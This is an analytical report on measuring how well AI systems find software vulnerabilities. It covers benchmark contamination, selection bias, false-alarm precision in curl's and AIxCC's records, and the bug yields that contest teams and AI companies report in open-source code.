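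The CyberGym-E2E comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts a run as a success if the agent found and repaired any bug, listed or not. A model that remembered a listed bug would have an advantage mainly in finding that bug, so comparing the rates for listed bugs would be a better test.

GPT-4.1's unguided results on CyberGym are more reassuring. Without a description, it found 5 of the 142 newer bugs, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole set. On BountyBench, bugs worth $7,920 of the $9,700 in detected bounties became public only after the model's cutoff, so at most a fifth of that value could have come from reading the reports. Both results come from a handful of finds, but they suggest that the agents were searching for bugs rather than recalling them.

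This kind of check stops working as models get newer. CyberGym's latest bug dates from 21 April 2025 and Opus 4.5's cutoff is May 2025, so the original set has no unseen bugs for Opus 4.5 or any model with a later cutoff. Shi and colleagues had to add recent vulnerabilities to make their comparison. The 2025 results therefore can't show whether memory contributed to the scores above 80% in 2026. depthfirst also points out that developers optimise their systems for a test set once it is public. That can raise scores even if no model has memorised any of the bugs.

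The rate on bugs disclosed after the cutoff is the better starting point for a forecast if there are at least a hundred or so such bugs. If there are fewer, it seems reasonable to allow for the overall rate being up to 40% too high.

### Bugs that somebody already found

Even without contamination, the sample would be biased, because a backtest can include only vulnerabilities that a person or tool has already found. CyberGym contains vulnerabilities that fuzzers could reach and that cause a detectable memory error. BountyBench contains flaws that an organisation considered worth paying for.

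The benchmarks' builders narrow the selection further. Zhu and colleagues left out vulnerabilities they could not reproduce. Shi and colleagues dropped about half of their candidates at the first step because the developers' notes on the repair were uninformative or covered several issues. They dropped more because the program wouldn't build or its tests were inadequate, and the first 615 tasks were roughly a fifth of the original pool. These choices are sensible for a benchmark that has to run reliably, but well-documented bugs in programs that build easily may also be easier to find. Nobody seems to have checked whether they are.

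How much the selection matters depends on how similar the system is to whatever found the bugs. In a separate trial in CyberGym, Wang and colleagues let agents search the current versions of 431 projects without any description. GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 found seven, including four of GPT-5's 22, or 18% (interval 7% to 39%). In the benchmark, GPT-4.1 found 3.5% of the bugs that fuzzers had found, which is half the lower end of that interval. The two trials used different versions of the code, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result is what we would expect if language models tend to find the same bugs as each other and different ones from fuzzers.

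A backtest on fuzzer-found bugs could underestimate a language model that is good at finding other kinds of flaws. More often, it probably overestimates how many bugs a system will find in old code, because years of fuzzing have already removed the easy ones.

Wang and colleagues regard the same trial as evidence that CyberGym scores reliably indicate real-world ability, since GPT-5 also beat GPT-4.1 on bugs that were described to the models. But with only two models, the rankings had an even chance of matching by luck.

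### Does 60% on a benchmark mean 60% in the wild?

Earlier tests in Kang's field had suggested that AI agents could exploit about 60% of real vulnerabilities, and he asked, "can AI actually find 60% of all vulnerabilities in the wild?" He thought the answer depended on whether the test sets were representative. Researchers had assembled them ad hoc, and a researcher who picks vulnerabilities by hand may well pick ones that suit the agent.

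CVE-Bench was meant to avoid this by taking its vulnerabilities from a fixed period, 1 May to 14 June 2024, and applying the same criteria to all of them. The success rate fell to 10–15%. Part of the drop may come from differences in the agents and tasks, but it shows how much a reported success rate can depend on who chooses the bugs.

Sampling by date makes the 40 tasks roughly representative of critical, reproducible vulnerabilities published in those six weeks in open-source web applications. Four successes out of 40 give an interval of 4% to 23% for the success rate on that group. The sample provides no direct evidence about vulnerabilities outside the group, including all the undiscovered ones.

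We can work out how much this leaves open. Let w be the share of a program's bugs that belong to the kind tested, and r the detection rate on those bugs. The detection rate on all the program's bugs must then lie between

w × r and w × r + (1 − w)

The lower limit assumes that the system finds none of the undiscovered bugs, and the upper limit assumes that it finds all of them. Suppose an old version of a program had 100 bugs, of which people have since discovered 30, and a system finds 12 of those 30. Its backtest score is 40%, but its true detection rate could be from 12% to 82%. Testing it on more discovered bugs would make the 40% more precise but would leave the range almost as wide.

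So the answer to Kang's question is no, unless there is reason to think the undiscovered bugs are about as easy to find as the discovered ones. That may be roughly true for code that nobody has searched much, but it almost certainly isn't for a library that has been fuzzed for years.

### A sound backtest

Together, the three benchmarks show what a test would need to estimate a detection rate for deployment, though none was designed for this.

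The test should start from a date instead of a list of bugs. The evaluator takes the code as it stood just after the model's knowledge cutoff and counts every vulnerability that was present in that copy but disclosed later. This avoids most contamination from training data and stops anyone from picking convenient bugs. The system must have no internet access, because the fixes are now public, and the copy shouldn't include any later project history.

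The system should search without a description of the bug or any hint about which part of the program contains it. If the target code has no harnesses, the system should have to write its own.

The budget should be fixed in advance and match what the user intends to spend, because it can greatly change the results. At $1 per task in CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2-Codex found and repaired a bug in 4.4% of tasks, eleven times the 0.4% for Opus 4.5. At $10 they were almost level, at 20.7% and 19.2%. Without a spending cap, Opus reached 34.1%.

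Each search should also be repeated several times, because an agent that fails once may succeed on another try. CVE-Bench used five runs and BountyBench up to three. The success rate over several runs has to be measured because it can't be calculated from the rate for a single run. Suppose a system finds 20% of bugs in one run. If it has a 20% chance of finding each bug, five independent runs would find 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it instead has a 40% chance of finding half of the bugs and no chance of finding the rest, five runs would find only 46%. The second case is probably more realistic, since Shi and colleagues report that tasks an agent fails once overwhelmingly fail again if it gets no guidance.

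Finally, the system should get credit for real bugs that aren't on the list. During CyberGym's main tests, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed programs even after the listed bug had supposedly been fixed. Some of these inputs exposed 18 incomplete fixes, where the benchmark's answer key was wrong, and others led to nine vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. A strict grader would have marked all of these as failures. But somebody has to confirm such finds and remove duplicates before they count, or the system will get credit for false alarms.

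If the system also finds bugs outside the list, evaluators can estimate the total number of bugs from the overlap between its findings and the list. Suppose people have disclosed 40 vulnerabilities in the old code since the cutoff, and the system finds 10 of them plus 14 others that maintainers confirm. Its detection rate on the listed bugs is 25%, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 40 × 24 / 10, or 96 bugs. If the same system finds 40% of planted bugs in similar code on the same budget, the transfer ratio is 25/40, or about 0.6. This ratio is probably an upper limit, because the system and the people who found the listed bugs will both have found the easy ones first.

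The existing results can't replace this test. Opus 4.5 found and repaired 7.6% of the listed bugs in CyberGym-E2E, and typical AIxCC systems found around 40% of the planted ones. Dividing the two rates gives about 0.2, but they aren't comparable because the AIxCC teams used other models and spent hundreds or thousands of dollars per challenge instead of $10, and their systems could keep searching after the first find. To measure the ratio, someone would have to run one system on both sets of bugs under the same conditions.

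The hardest part of a backtest may be waiting for bugs to come to light. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. A backtest that allows only three months will have a short list of mostly easy bugs. Allowing a year gives a better list, but the model being tested may be out of date by then.

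## False alarms when real flaws are rare

A backtest measures what share of the real flaws a system finds. Its users also have to deal with false reports, and the number they get depends heavily on how rare real flaws are in the code. Because real flaws are rarer in ordinary software than in a contest, nearly all of a tool's reports there can be wrong, even if the same tool was nearly always right in the contest.

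### The same tool on two sets of code

Precision depends on prevalence (p), the detection rate (d) and the false-positive rate (f), which is the share of sound items that a tool flags. An item can be a function, a file or a warning from another tool. Out of all the items, the tool rightly flags p × d and wrongly flags (1 − p) × f, so

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a tool has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Of the 13 static-analysis reports that the AIxCC finalists had to assess, 8 were valid and 5 were not. On average, this tool would accept 6.4 of the valid reports and 1 of the invalid ones, for a precision of 6.4/7.4, or 86%. If it instead assessed 1,000 items, 10 of them flawed, it would on average flag 8 of the flawed items and 198 of the 990 sound ones, for a precision of 8/206, or about 4%.

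The calculation is easier to do in your head with odds:

odds that a flagged item is real = odds before flagging × d / f

For this tool, d/f is 4, so odds of 8 to 5 become 32 to 5, and odds of 1 to 99 become 4 to 99.

| Share of items with a flaw | Precision if f = 20% | Precision if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 13 | 86% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 7% |

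When flaws are rare, a better detection rate hardly improves precision. If 1 in 100 items is flawed, perfect detection would raise this tool's precision only from 3.9% to 4.8%. To reach 50%, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. By the rule of three, an evaluator must test about 300 sound items without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

### Thirteen reports

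Five of the 13 reports in AIxCC were invalid, so a system that called every report valid would have judged 8 correctly. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 correctly and Shellphish judged 9. The 95% Wilson interval for 10 out of 13 runs from 50% to 92%, so 42-b3yond-6ug's result is barely distinguishable from coin-flipping.

A total of 10 also doesn't determine the false-positive rate. A system could reach it by accepting all eight valid reports and three of the five invalid ones, a false-positive rate of 60%. If 1 item in 100 had a flaw, its precision would be under 2%. Another system could reach the same total by rejecting all five invalid reports and accepting only five of the valid ones. Its measured false-positive rate would be zero, but with only five trials the true rate could be as high as 45%.

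Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and FuzzingBrain mostly avoided the problem by relying on proofs. Their systems called a report valid when it matched a crash they had already produced. The lack of a matching crash doesn't refute a report, so these systems had no way to reject the five invalid reports. Team Atlanta's system also wrongly matched two of those five to crashes.

The organisers chose the mix of 8 to 5, and every valid report described a flaw that could crash a harness. In a company's real alert queue, the reports come from whatever tools the company runs, so nobody chooses the mix, and most of the reports may be wrong. Some valid reports also describe flaws that could not crash a harness.

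### One kernel flaw, a hundred runs

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) gives a better idea of how a language model behaves when it doesn't have to prove its findings. Heelan, a security researcher, tested OpenAI's o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, meaning that the program goes on using memory it has already released.

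He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, enough to understand the flaw, and ran the same request 100 times. The model had no tools and couldn't run the code. He told it to look for use-after-free flaws and to prefer reporting none to reporting false ones.

The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66, and produced 28 false reports. These counts add up to 102 rather than 100, so at least one is slightly off. About 22% of the model's 36 reports were right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

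Repeating the search raises the chance of finding the flaw but also produces more false reports. If each run has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, 25 runs would have an 88% chance of finding it and would produce about seven false reports, which is tolerable for a serious kernel flaw.

However, every run was on code that contained a flaw. Suppose that only 1 in 100 similar pieces of code has one, and that the model makes false reports about sound code as often as it did about the flawed code. One run on each of 100 pieces would yield, on average, 28 false reports and 0.08 real ones, or about one real report in 350. Heelan didn't run the model on sound code, so the true proportion could be higher or lower.

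Heelan also gave o3 a larger piece of code, about 12,000 lines covering all the commands that ksmbd handles. o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but its other reports included a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, the zero-day in his title. He puts the ratio of signal to noise in this case at about 1 to 50.

The model is from early 2025, and newer ones have much higher detection rates, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems. Heelan expected the ratio to improve, and he thought a high share of false alarms wouldn't matter if something could check the results automatically.

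### Requiring a failing input

AIxCC's proofs of vulnerability were such a check. Suppose a system tries to build a failing input for each of the 206 items that the tool flagged above, 8 of which are real. If it succeeds for 6 of the 8 real flaws and 1 of the 198 false alarms, precision rises from 4% to 86%. The false alarm might get through because the fault is in the harness instead of the program, a case that the contest rules excluded. But the check also removes two real flaws, lowering the detection rate from 80% to 60%.

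The accuracy factor by which DARPA multiplied each challenge's points was

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate, including patches and report verdicts. At 90% accuracy the penalty is negligible. At 50% a team loses 6% of its points, at 40% it loses 13%, and at 4% it would lose 85%.

This rule penalizes wrong submissions only lightly when r is in the middle of its range. Suppose a system has eight accurate submissions of equal value and could also submit eight guesses, only one of which is right. If it submits them all, r falls to 9/16 and the multiplier to 0.96, but its score still rises from 8 to about 8.7. A maintainer who had to investigate the seven wrong guesses by hand might not find the system more useful.

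Duplicate proofs that worked didn't lower a team's accuracy, but only the last one scored, and it earned fewer points the later it was submitted. Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 proofs of one bug and has a recorded proof accuracy of 100%.

Five of the seven finalists had proof accuracy above 80%, while FuzzingBrain had exactly 80% and Theori had 61.8% (34 of 55). Across all teams, 84% of counted proofs (203 of 241) were correct, and Theori submitted 21 of the 38 wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of Theori's and FuzzingBrain's errors to bursts on a few challenges. The penalty still kept Theori out of second place, mainly because its patches were even less accurate than its proofs.

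The 84% is not the precision that a maintainer would see. A wrong proof is an input that doesn't cause a failure, and a computer can detect that by running it. Nearly every report that passes this check describes a real failure, but somebody still has to decide whether the failure is a security problem.

### What the curl project received

The curl project, whose software transfers data over networks, has published unusually detailed records of how such decisions turn out. It began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, its lead developer, Stenberg, gave an early count of 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) were confirmed security problems.

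By July 2025, the share of that year's reports that described real vulnerabilities had fallen to about 5% (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports. The remaining 75% or so were wrong for other reasons, or he couldn't identify them as machine-written. The 5% is therefore the precision of all the reports together, and the precision of AI-written reports alone is unknown.

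Screening such a queue with the 80/20 tool would help only a little. The share of reports that are genuine would rise from 5% to 17%, but the tool would discard one genuine vulnerability in five.

The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg complained that worthless submissions took "a serious mental toll to manage" (quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*). But he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

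In May 2026 Stenberg described a scan of curl with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by a language model, another party ran the model on 178,000 lines of code and passed the results to the project. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, quoted by Tsai, says the security team agreed with one. Three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The flaw that the team accepted was of low severity.

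One out of five is 20%, but the interval runs from 4% to 62%, so the scan is weak evidence of the model's precision in general. Three other AI tools had also searched the code already, prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes, according to daily.dev's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Each fix lowers prevalence, which makes the next tool look less precise even if it is just as good.

Still, by October the project had fixes ready for 22 more vulnerabilities, one of high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Some may have been introduced after the scan, but others were probably already in the code when it was scanned.

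A larger batch came in November 2026 from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an email that announced 45 vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers' initial verdicts were:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

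The precision of this batch is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if all real problems count. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks problems were labeled as vulnerabilities much too readily. The project had also recently tightened its criteria for a low-severity vulnerability, so more of the 45 reports would probably have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

He adds that 11% is below the average for all reports in 2026. If so, the average had more than doubled from 5% in early 2025. Better models may explain some of the increase, but the end of payments probably also drove away people hoping for easy money.

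Anthropic's own figures for Mythos Preview look much better. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the company says reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

These results may conflict less with curl's than they seem. If "valid" includes any real fault, the OSS Scanner batch did equally well, at 91%. The remaining gap could come from who judged the findings and which ones they judged. Security firms assessed Anthropic's sample, while curl's maintainers decided what counts as a vulnerability in their own software. The sample also contained only findings the model had rated serious, whereas 44 of curl's 45 came rated low. A forecaster should therefore settle who will confirm the findings, and by what standard, before choosing a precision.

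### What a crash can and cannot show

The OSS Scanner reports came with reproducers, which are files or steps that demonstrate the problem. The maintainers still decided that 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities. Demonstrating a fault doesn't show that an attacker could gain anything from it. Stenberg notes that AI tools often report faults that no user has ever run into.

Requiring a crash also hides some serious flaws. Suppose an online shop lets any logged-in customer open any other customer's invoices. This authorisation flaw doesn't crash the program, because the program is doing what its developers wrote. Similarly, a program with a logic error might accept an expired certificate and carry on normally. A fuzzer that watches for crashes would miss both flaws.

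Sanitizers can extend the method to some other faults, which is how AIxCC could include path traversal in Java. But this works only if someone can specify in advance what the program must never do. A general rule against reading outside an array is fairly easy to write, while rules about who may see which invoice are different for every program.

Flaws that depend on timing can also be hard to prove. An AIxCC proof was a single input that had to cause the failure reliably. The zero-day that Heelan found with o3 corrupts memory, but only when two connections interfere with each other at the right moment, so a system could have trouble proving it under those rules.

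curl's records suggest how much this can matter. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project confirmed in 2026 up to November, Stenberg attributes 14, or 17%, to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Those are the kind that crash-based methods find best. Some of the other 67 may also cause a crash or a hang, so 17% isn't a strict ceiling. But if a system could prove only those 14, its detection rate on curl's vulnerabilities couldn't exceed 17%, however well it searched. Its high precision would give no hint of this.

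### Review time as a limit on yield

Precision also affects how many flaws get fixed, because reviewers have limited time. Suppose a project has H hours a week for security reports. Judging one report takes t hours, and fixing a real flaw takes another F hours. For each real flaw, the reviewers have to read 1/precision reports on average, so as long as there are enough reports to fill the time,

flaws fixed per week = H / (t / precision + F)

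The table assumes 20 hours a week, 2 hours to judge a report, and 6 hours to fix a flaw. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| Precision | Flaws fixed per week |
|---|---|
| 86% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 1.3 |
| 11% | 0.8 |
| 4% | 0.4 |
| 2% | 0.2 |

A drop in precision from 86% to 50% reduces output by only about a sixth, because at high precision most of the working time is spent on fixing. A drop from 11% to 4% reduces output by more than half, because nearly all the time is then spent reading wrong reports.

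When reviewers don't have time to read every report, a system with a higher detection rate can lead to fewer fixes. Suppose one system files 100 reports, 40 of them real, and another files 1,000 reports, 80 of them real. A team that can read only 100 reports will find 40 real flaws with the first system and about 8 with the second. The second system would do better if it listed the reports most likely to be real first. Theori's system did something like this in AIxCC, using the language model's confidence to rank possible bugs.

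curl has run into this limit. In early 2025 the project received about two reports a week, so the 45 from OSS Scanner were equal to more than five months of submissions at that rate. Forty-one of them identified real problems, and eleven of those were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about the batch. He said that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

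The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 because handling them had crowded out other work. Even a perfect system would therefore have had no confirmed findings in curl that month.

Attackers don't face the same limit. They can test each suspected flaw on their own copy of the software, ignore the failures, and stop as soon as one works. They don't have to judge the remaining reports or fix anything, so a precision too low for a team of volunteers to handle may be good enough for them.

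## What automated systems have found in unseeded code

After the AIxCC final, several of the contest's systems searched ordinary open-source projects, and AI companies began their own larger searches. They have reported thousands of bugs in unseeded code. These reports are the best check we have on contest-based estimates, but we can calculate a yield from them only if we also know how much code each system searched and who confirmed the bugs.

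### Out of the contest cloud

All seven finalists published their code, but more than half a year later few people outside the teams could run it. The teams had built their systems around the contest's Microsoft Azure environment, which no longer exists (Chin, Kim and colleagues, *OSS-CRS*, 2026). Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Four other teams later added a local version of their system or a guide to running it locally.

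Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems on one machine and caps what they spend on language models. Moving three of Atlantis's bug-finding parts to it took about one, three and four working days. Most of the work went into replacing the contest's interface for submitting proofs, its cloud scheduling and its build methods. Assumptions about installed tools and folder layouts that had held in the contest often failed on other projects. The team left out a component that works out mathematically which inputs lead down a given path, because it failed on too many projects. That component had produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's contest results.

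One remaining contest condition is that OSS-CRS works only on projects in the OSS-Fuzz format with at least one harness, so somebody still has to write harnesses for other code.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the contest versions produced data for a scoring program, so the teams also had to adapt their systems to write reports that maintainers could read. Trail of Bits built a new system for medical devices, whose software usually comes as compiled binaries. FuzzingBrain added a check of each crash against the library's documented threat model, which describes the kinds of attack its maintainers want to defend against.

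### What the contest teams have found since

Chin and colleagues ran the ported Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects with between 3,000 and almost 2 million lines of code. Some had only just joined OSS-Fuzz, while others had been fuzzed for years. Each search had 16 processor cores, 24 hours and $50 for language models. Atlantis found 10 previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. By the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one more and not yet replied to the other six reports.

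Woeste gives later totals for three teams, and FuzzingBrain has published two updates of its own.

| Search | Reported | Confirmed, including fixed | Fixed | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis on OSS-CRS, first trial | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Team Atlanta with OSS-CRS, 2026 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 16 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug, 2026 | 22 | not given | not given | not given |
| FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | 62 | 43 | 36 | 26 |
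| FuzzingBrain, spring 2026 | 103 | 70 | 58 | 56 |

The rows can't be added up because some of them overlap. Team Atlanta's 25 probably include the 10 from the trial, and FuzzingBrain's 103 include its earlier 62. Of the 22 bugs from 42-b3yond-6ug, 12 are in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 are in ordinary programs such as the directory server OpenLDAP. FuzzingBrain also found bugs in OpenLDAP.

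FuzzingBrain's own account supports 62 as the number of reports. FuzzingBrain rated 4 of them critical, 18 high, 32 medium and 3 low, which leaves 5 without a rating. Judging by their names, two of the six entries for CUPS, a printing system, seem to be bugs in fuzzing harnesses rather than in CUPS itself. The team puts its false-positive rate below 5%. But the spring update counts 103 reports, of which 70 are confirmed and 33 pending, so any that maintainers rejected must have been left out. The rate will be easier to judge once the pending reports are settled.

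DARPA also paid the finalists to keep searching. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had received $830,000 of a possible $1.4 million. The article doesn't say that maintainers confirmed all 83.

The reported 83 vulnerabilities may be a count of payments. No finalist could earn more than $10,000 per project, so $830,000 means at least 83 payments, each for one team's work on one project. That leaves exactly one vulnerability per payment, which could also mean that no team found two bugs in the same project. Cybersecurity Dive interviewed DARPA's Carney but did not attribute the number to him, so it needs checking against DARPA's own records before it is used in a forecast.

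### Google, Trail of Bits and OpenAI

AI companies' programmes start from a strong general model and usually have more people and money. Google says its Chrome security team developed Big Sleep, an AI agent that finds vulnerabilities, with two other Google groups, DeepMind and Project Zero. Big Sleep's first public batch, in August 2025, contained 20 vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, all had the same priority for fixing, but their impact ranged from low to high.

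A Google spokesperson told Dataconomy (2025) that a human expert checks the reports before they go out, but that each vulnerability was "found and reproduced by the AI agent without human intervention". Because an expert had screened the 20 vulnerabilities, their precision isn't the agent's own. Google's *A summer of security* points readers to a public list of Big Sleep's disclosed finds. Outsiders can count disclosures from such a list, but not the projects where Big Sleep found nothing.

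In 2026 Google ran a newer Gemini-based agent on Chrome. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. The average rose from fewer than 47 per version to 536. Google credits the agent with the surge, but 1,072 is the number of bugs fixed, not the number AI found, and outside researchers and ordinary fuzzing presumably found some of them.

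In late October 2026, Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs reported from its AI-assisted search of 70 open-source codebases. Of these, 466 had merged fixes, 213 had fixes waiting to be merged, and the other 1,357 were a mix of confirmed and merely reported bugs. The total includes reports closed during triage. Much of the published list consists of dozens of similar flaws in Scapy, a tool for handling network traffic, in which a malformed message stops a capture. Some titles are so similar that they may describe the same flaw. Someone else could count these bugs very differently, as with the five overflows in shadowsocks-libev in the AIxCC final. The page doesn't credit Buttercup, the company's contest system, so the total shouldn't count as an AIxCC result.

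Cybersecurity Dive mentions that OpenAI has a tool similar to Mythos Preview but gives no counts for it, so it offers forecasters nothing to compare with Anthropic's figures.

### Anthropic's disclosure figures

Anthropic publishes the most detailed record. When it introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. It has since kept a dashboard of findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models in open-source software. The table compares the May totals reproduced by The Decoder with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

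| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

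In the table, a candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produced, before anyone reviewed it. "Valid" includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers won't fix. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. Anthropic describes the 5,087 as vulnerabilities it has disclosed, but 63% of them went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, and those reports may contain false positives, according to the dashboard.

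Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number of reports to maintainers, were lower in November than in October because the company had discovered that many reported findings duplicated its own other findings.

Applying the 94% validity rate to all 37,966 candidates would give an unreliable estimate of almost 36,000 real bugs, because the firms hadn't reviewed a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to findings of critical and high severity. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) makes a more careful calculation. In May the model had rated 6,202 findings high or critical, and reviewers had confirmed that severity for 62.4% of the ones they assessed, so the company projected almost 3,900 findings of that severity. This still assumes that reviewers would confirm the same share of the unreviewed findings.

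The total also depends on who rates severity. The dashboard accepts a severity rating from Claude, the outside firm or the maintainer, and their ratings can differ sharply. For example, curl's maintainers accepted only 5 of 45 reported vulnerabilities.

Patches are better evidence that a bug was real and worth fixing, but they arrive slowly. Between May and November maintainers patched 532 findings, or about three a day. At that pace they would need almost four more years to patch everything Anthropic had reported by November. So the 629 patches are a lower limit on the number of real finds, and their number depends as much on the maintainers' workload as on the model's ability.

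Anthropic also says that about 50 partner organisations found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software within a month or so. Cloudflare, a network company, found 400 of these. Anthropic doesn't give the amount of code searched, the cost or a shared rule for severity, so the total can't be used to calculate a yield.

### Projects with no finds

Most announcements count only the projects in which the system found bugs. This inflates the yield because projects where the search failed drop out of the average. If a system searches 100 projects and finds a total of 15 bugs in 10 of them, its yield is 0.15 bugs per project, but the figures in an announcement of "15 bugs across 10 projects" give 1.5. The announced ratio can't fall below one, even for a poor system, because every project counted has at least one bug.

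We can estimate the size of this effect in a simple case. If all projects are equally buggy and finds occur independently with an average of λ per project, the average among projects with at least one find is

λ / (1 − e^(−λ))

Team Atlanta found 25 bugs in 16 projects, an average of 1.56 per project. If finds follow a Poisson distribution across all the projects searched, λ is about 0.97, which would mean that the team searched about 26 projects and found nothing in ten. If bugs instead cluster in a few neglected projects, the same published ratio could have come from a search of 50 or 200 projects.

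FuzzingBrain refers to "the 26 projects we tested" but names none in which it found nothing, so 26 probably also counts only the successes. Anthropic's figures for May allow a rough correction for this. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects, or 5.7 per project, but it had scanned more than 1,000 projects, so the average per scanned project was less than 1.6. The other 700 or more projects weren't all free of finds, since some had candidates still awaiting review. The November dashboard gives 680 projects with disclosures but doesn't give the number scanned.

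FuzzingBrain's results on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, include the crashes the team discarded, so they can be used to calculate a success rate. In two weeks, the team's system generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries that Chromium uses. The team reported 30 vulnerabilities, and maintainers had confirmed 16 of them by the time it published the result. It had discarded another 52 crashes during its own checks, so at most 30 of 82 crashes, or 37%, were worth reporting.

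The table shows the yields that can be calculated for open-source programs.

| Search | Searched | Confirmed | Confirmed yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis on OSS-CRS | 8 projects | 4 | 0.5 per project |
| FuzzingBrain on Chromium | 58 libraries | 16 | 0.28 per library |
| Trail of Bits | 70 codebases | 466 (merged fixes only) | 6.7 per codebase |
| Anthropic, to May 2026 | more than 1,000 projects | 1,726 | less than 1.7 per project |

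The 24-fold range isn't a reliable ranking, because a small image library and a large packet tool each count as one unit, and "confirmed" means a maintainer's verdict in some rows and a security firm's in another. The Trail of Bits yield is probably too low, because the company gives no total for confirmed bugs and the table counts only merged fixes. Anthropic's yield would rise if reviewers checked more of the 23,019 candidates. Chin and colleagues don't say whether all eight of their projects produced a bug.

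The trial of Atlantis is the closest thing to a repeat of the contest without planted bugs. Maintainers have so far confirmed four of the bugs it found in the trial, or 0.5 per repository. That is close to its rate in the contest final, where it proved 10 unplanted bugs in 24 repositories, or 0.42 per repository. But four bugs are too few for a reliable comparison, and the trial's rate will rise to 1.25 per repository if maintainers confirm the other six.

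The trial also looks much cheaper than the final, where Team Atlanta spent $103,300, though much of that went toward writing patches and finding planted bugs. If each project was searched once, using the models in the trial cost at most $400 in total, or $100 per confirmed bug, plus about 3,000 hours of processor time.

Further details are missing from most of the counts:

| Count | Projects searched without a find | Money spent | Who rated severity | Known human help |
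|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis on OSS-CRS, 10 | unclear | $50 cap on models per search | not given | researchers chose projects and reviewed patches |
| Team Atlanta, 25 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| FuzzingBrain, 103 | not given | not given | the team | people chose targets |
| Finalists' paid search, 83 | not given | prizes only | not given | teams proposed targets and dealt with maintainers |
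| Anthropic, 5,087 | not given for November | not given | Claude, outside firms or maintainers | outside firms reviewed some reports |

Team Atlanta says it gave $2 million, half of its prize, to a laboratory at Georgia Tech, partly to pay for running Atlantis on open-source projects. The money also covers research and scholarships, and Team Atlanta doesn't break it down, so dividing it by the 25 finds wouldn't give a meaningful cost per find.

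### Contracts with a known flaw and contracts with none

Only one of these studies, by Xiao, Killian and colleagues in a project with Anthropic, ran similar agents both on code with known flaws and on code with no known flaws. The researchers tested the agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The contracts' code is often public, and a flaw may let anyone take the money. The tests used only simulated copies of the blockchains, so the researchers could measure what an attack would have earned without taking any money.

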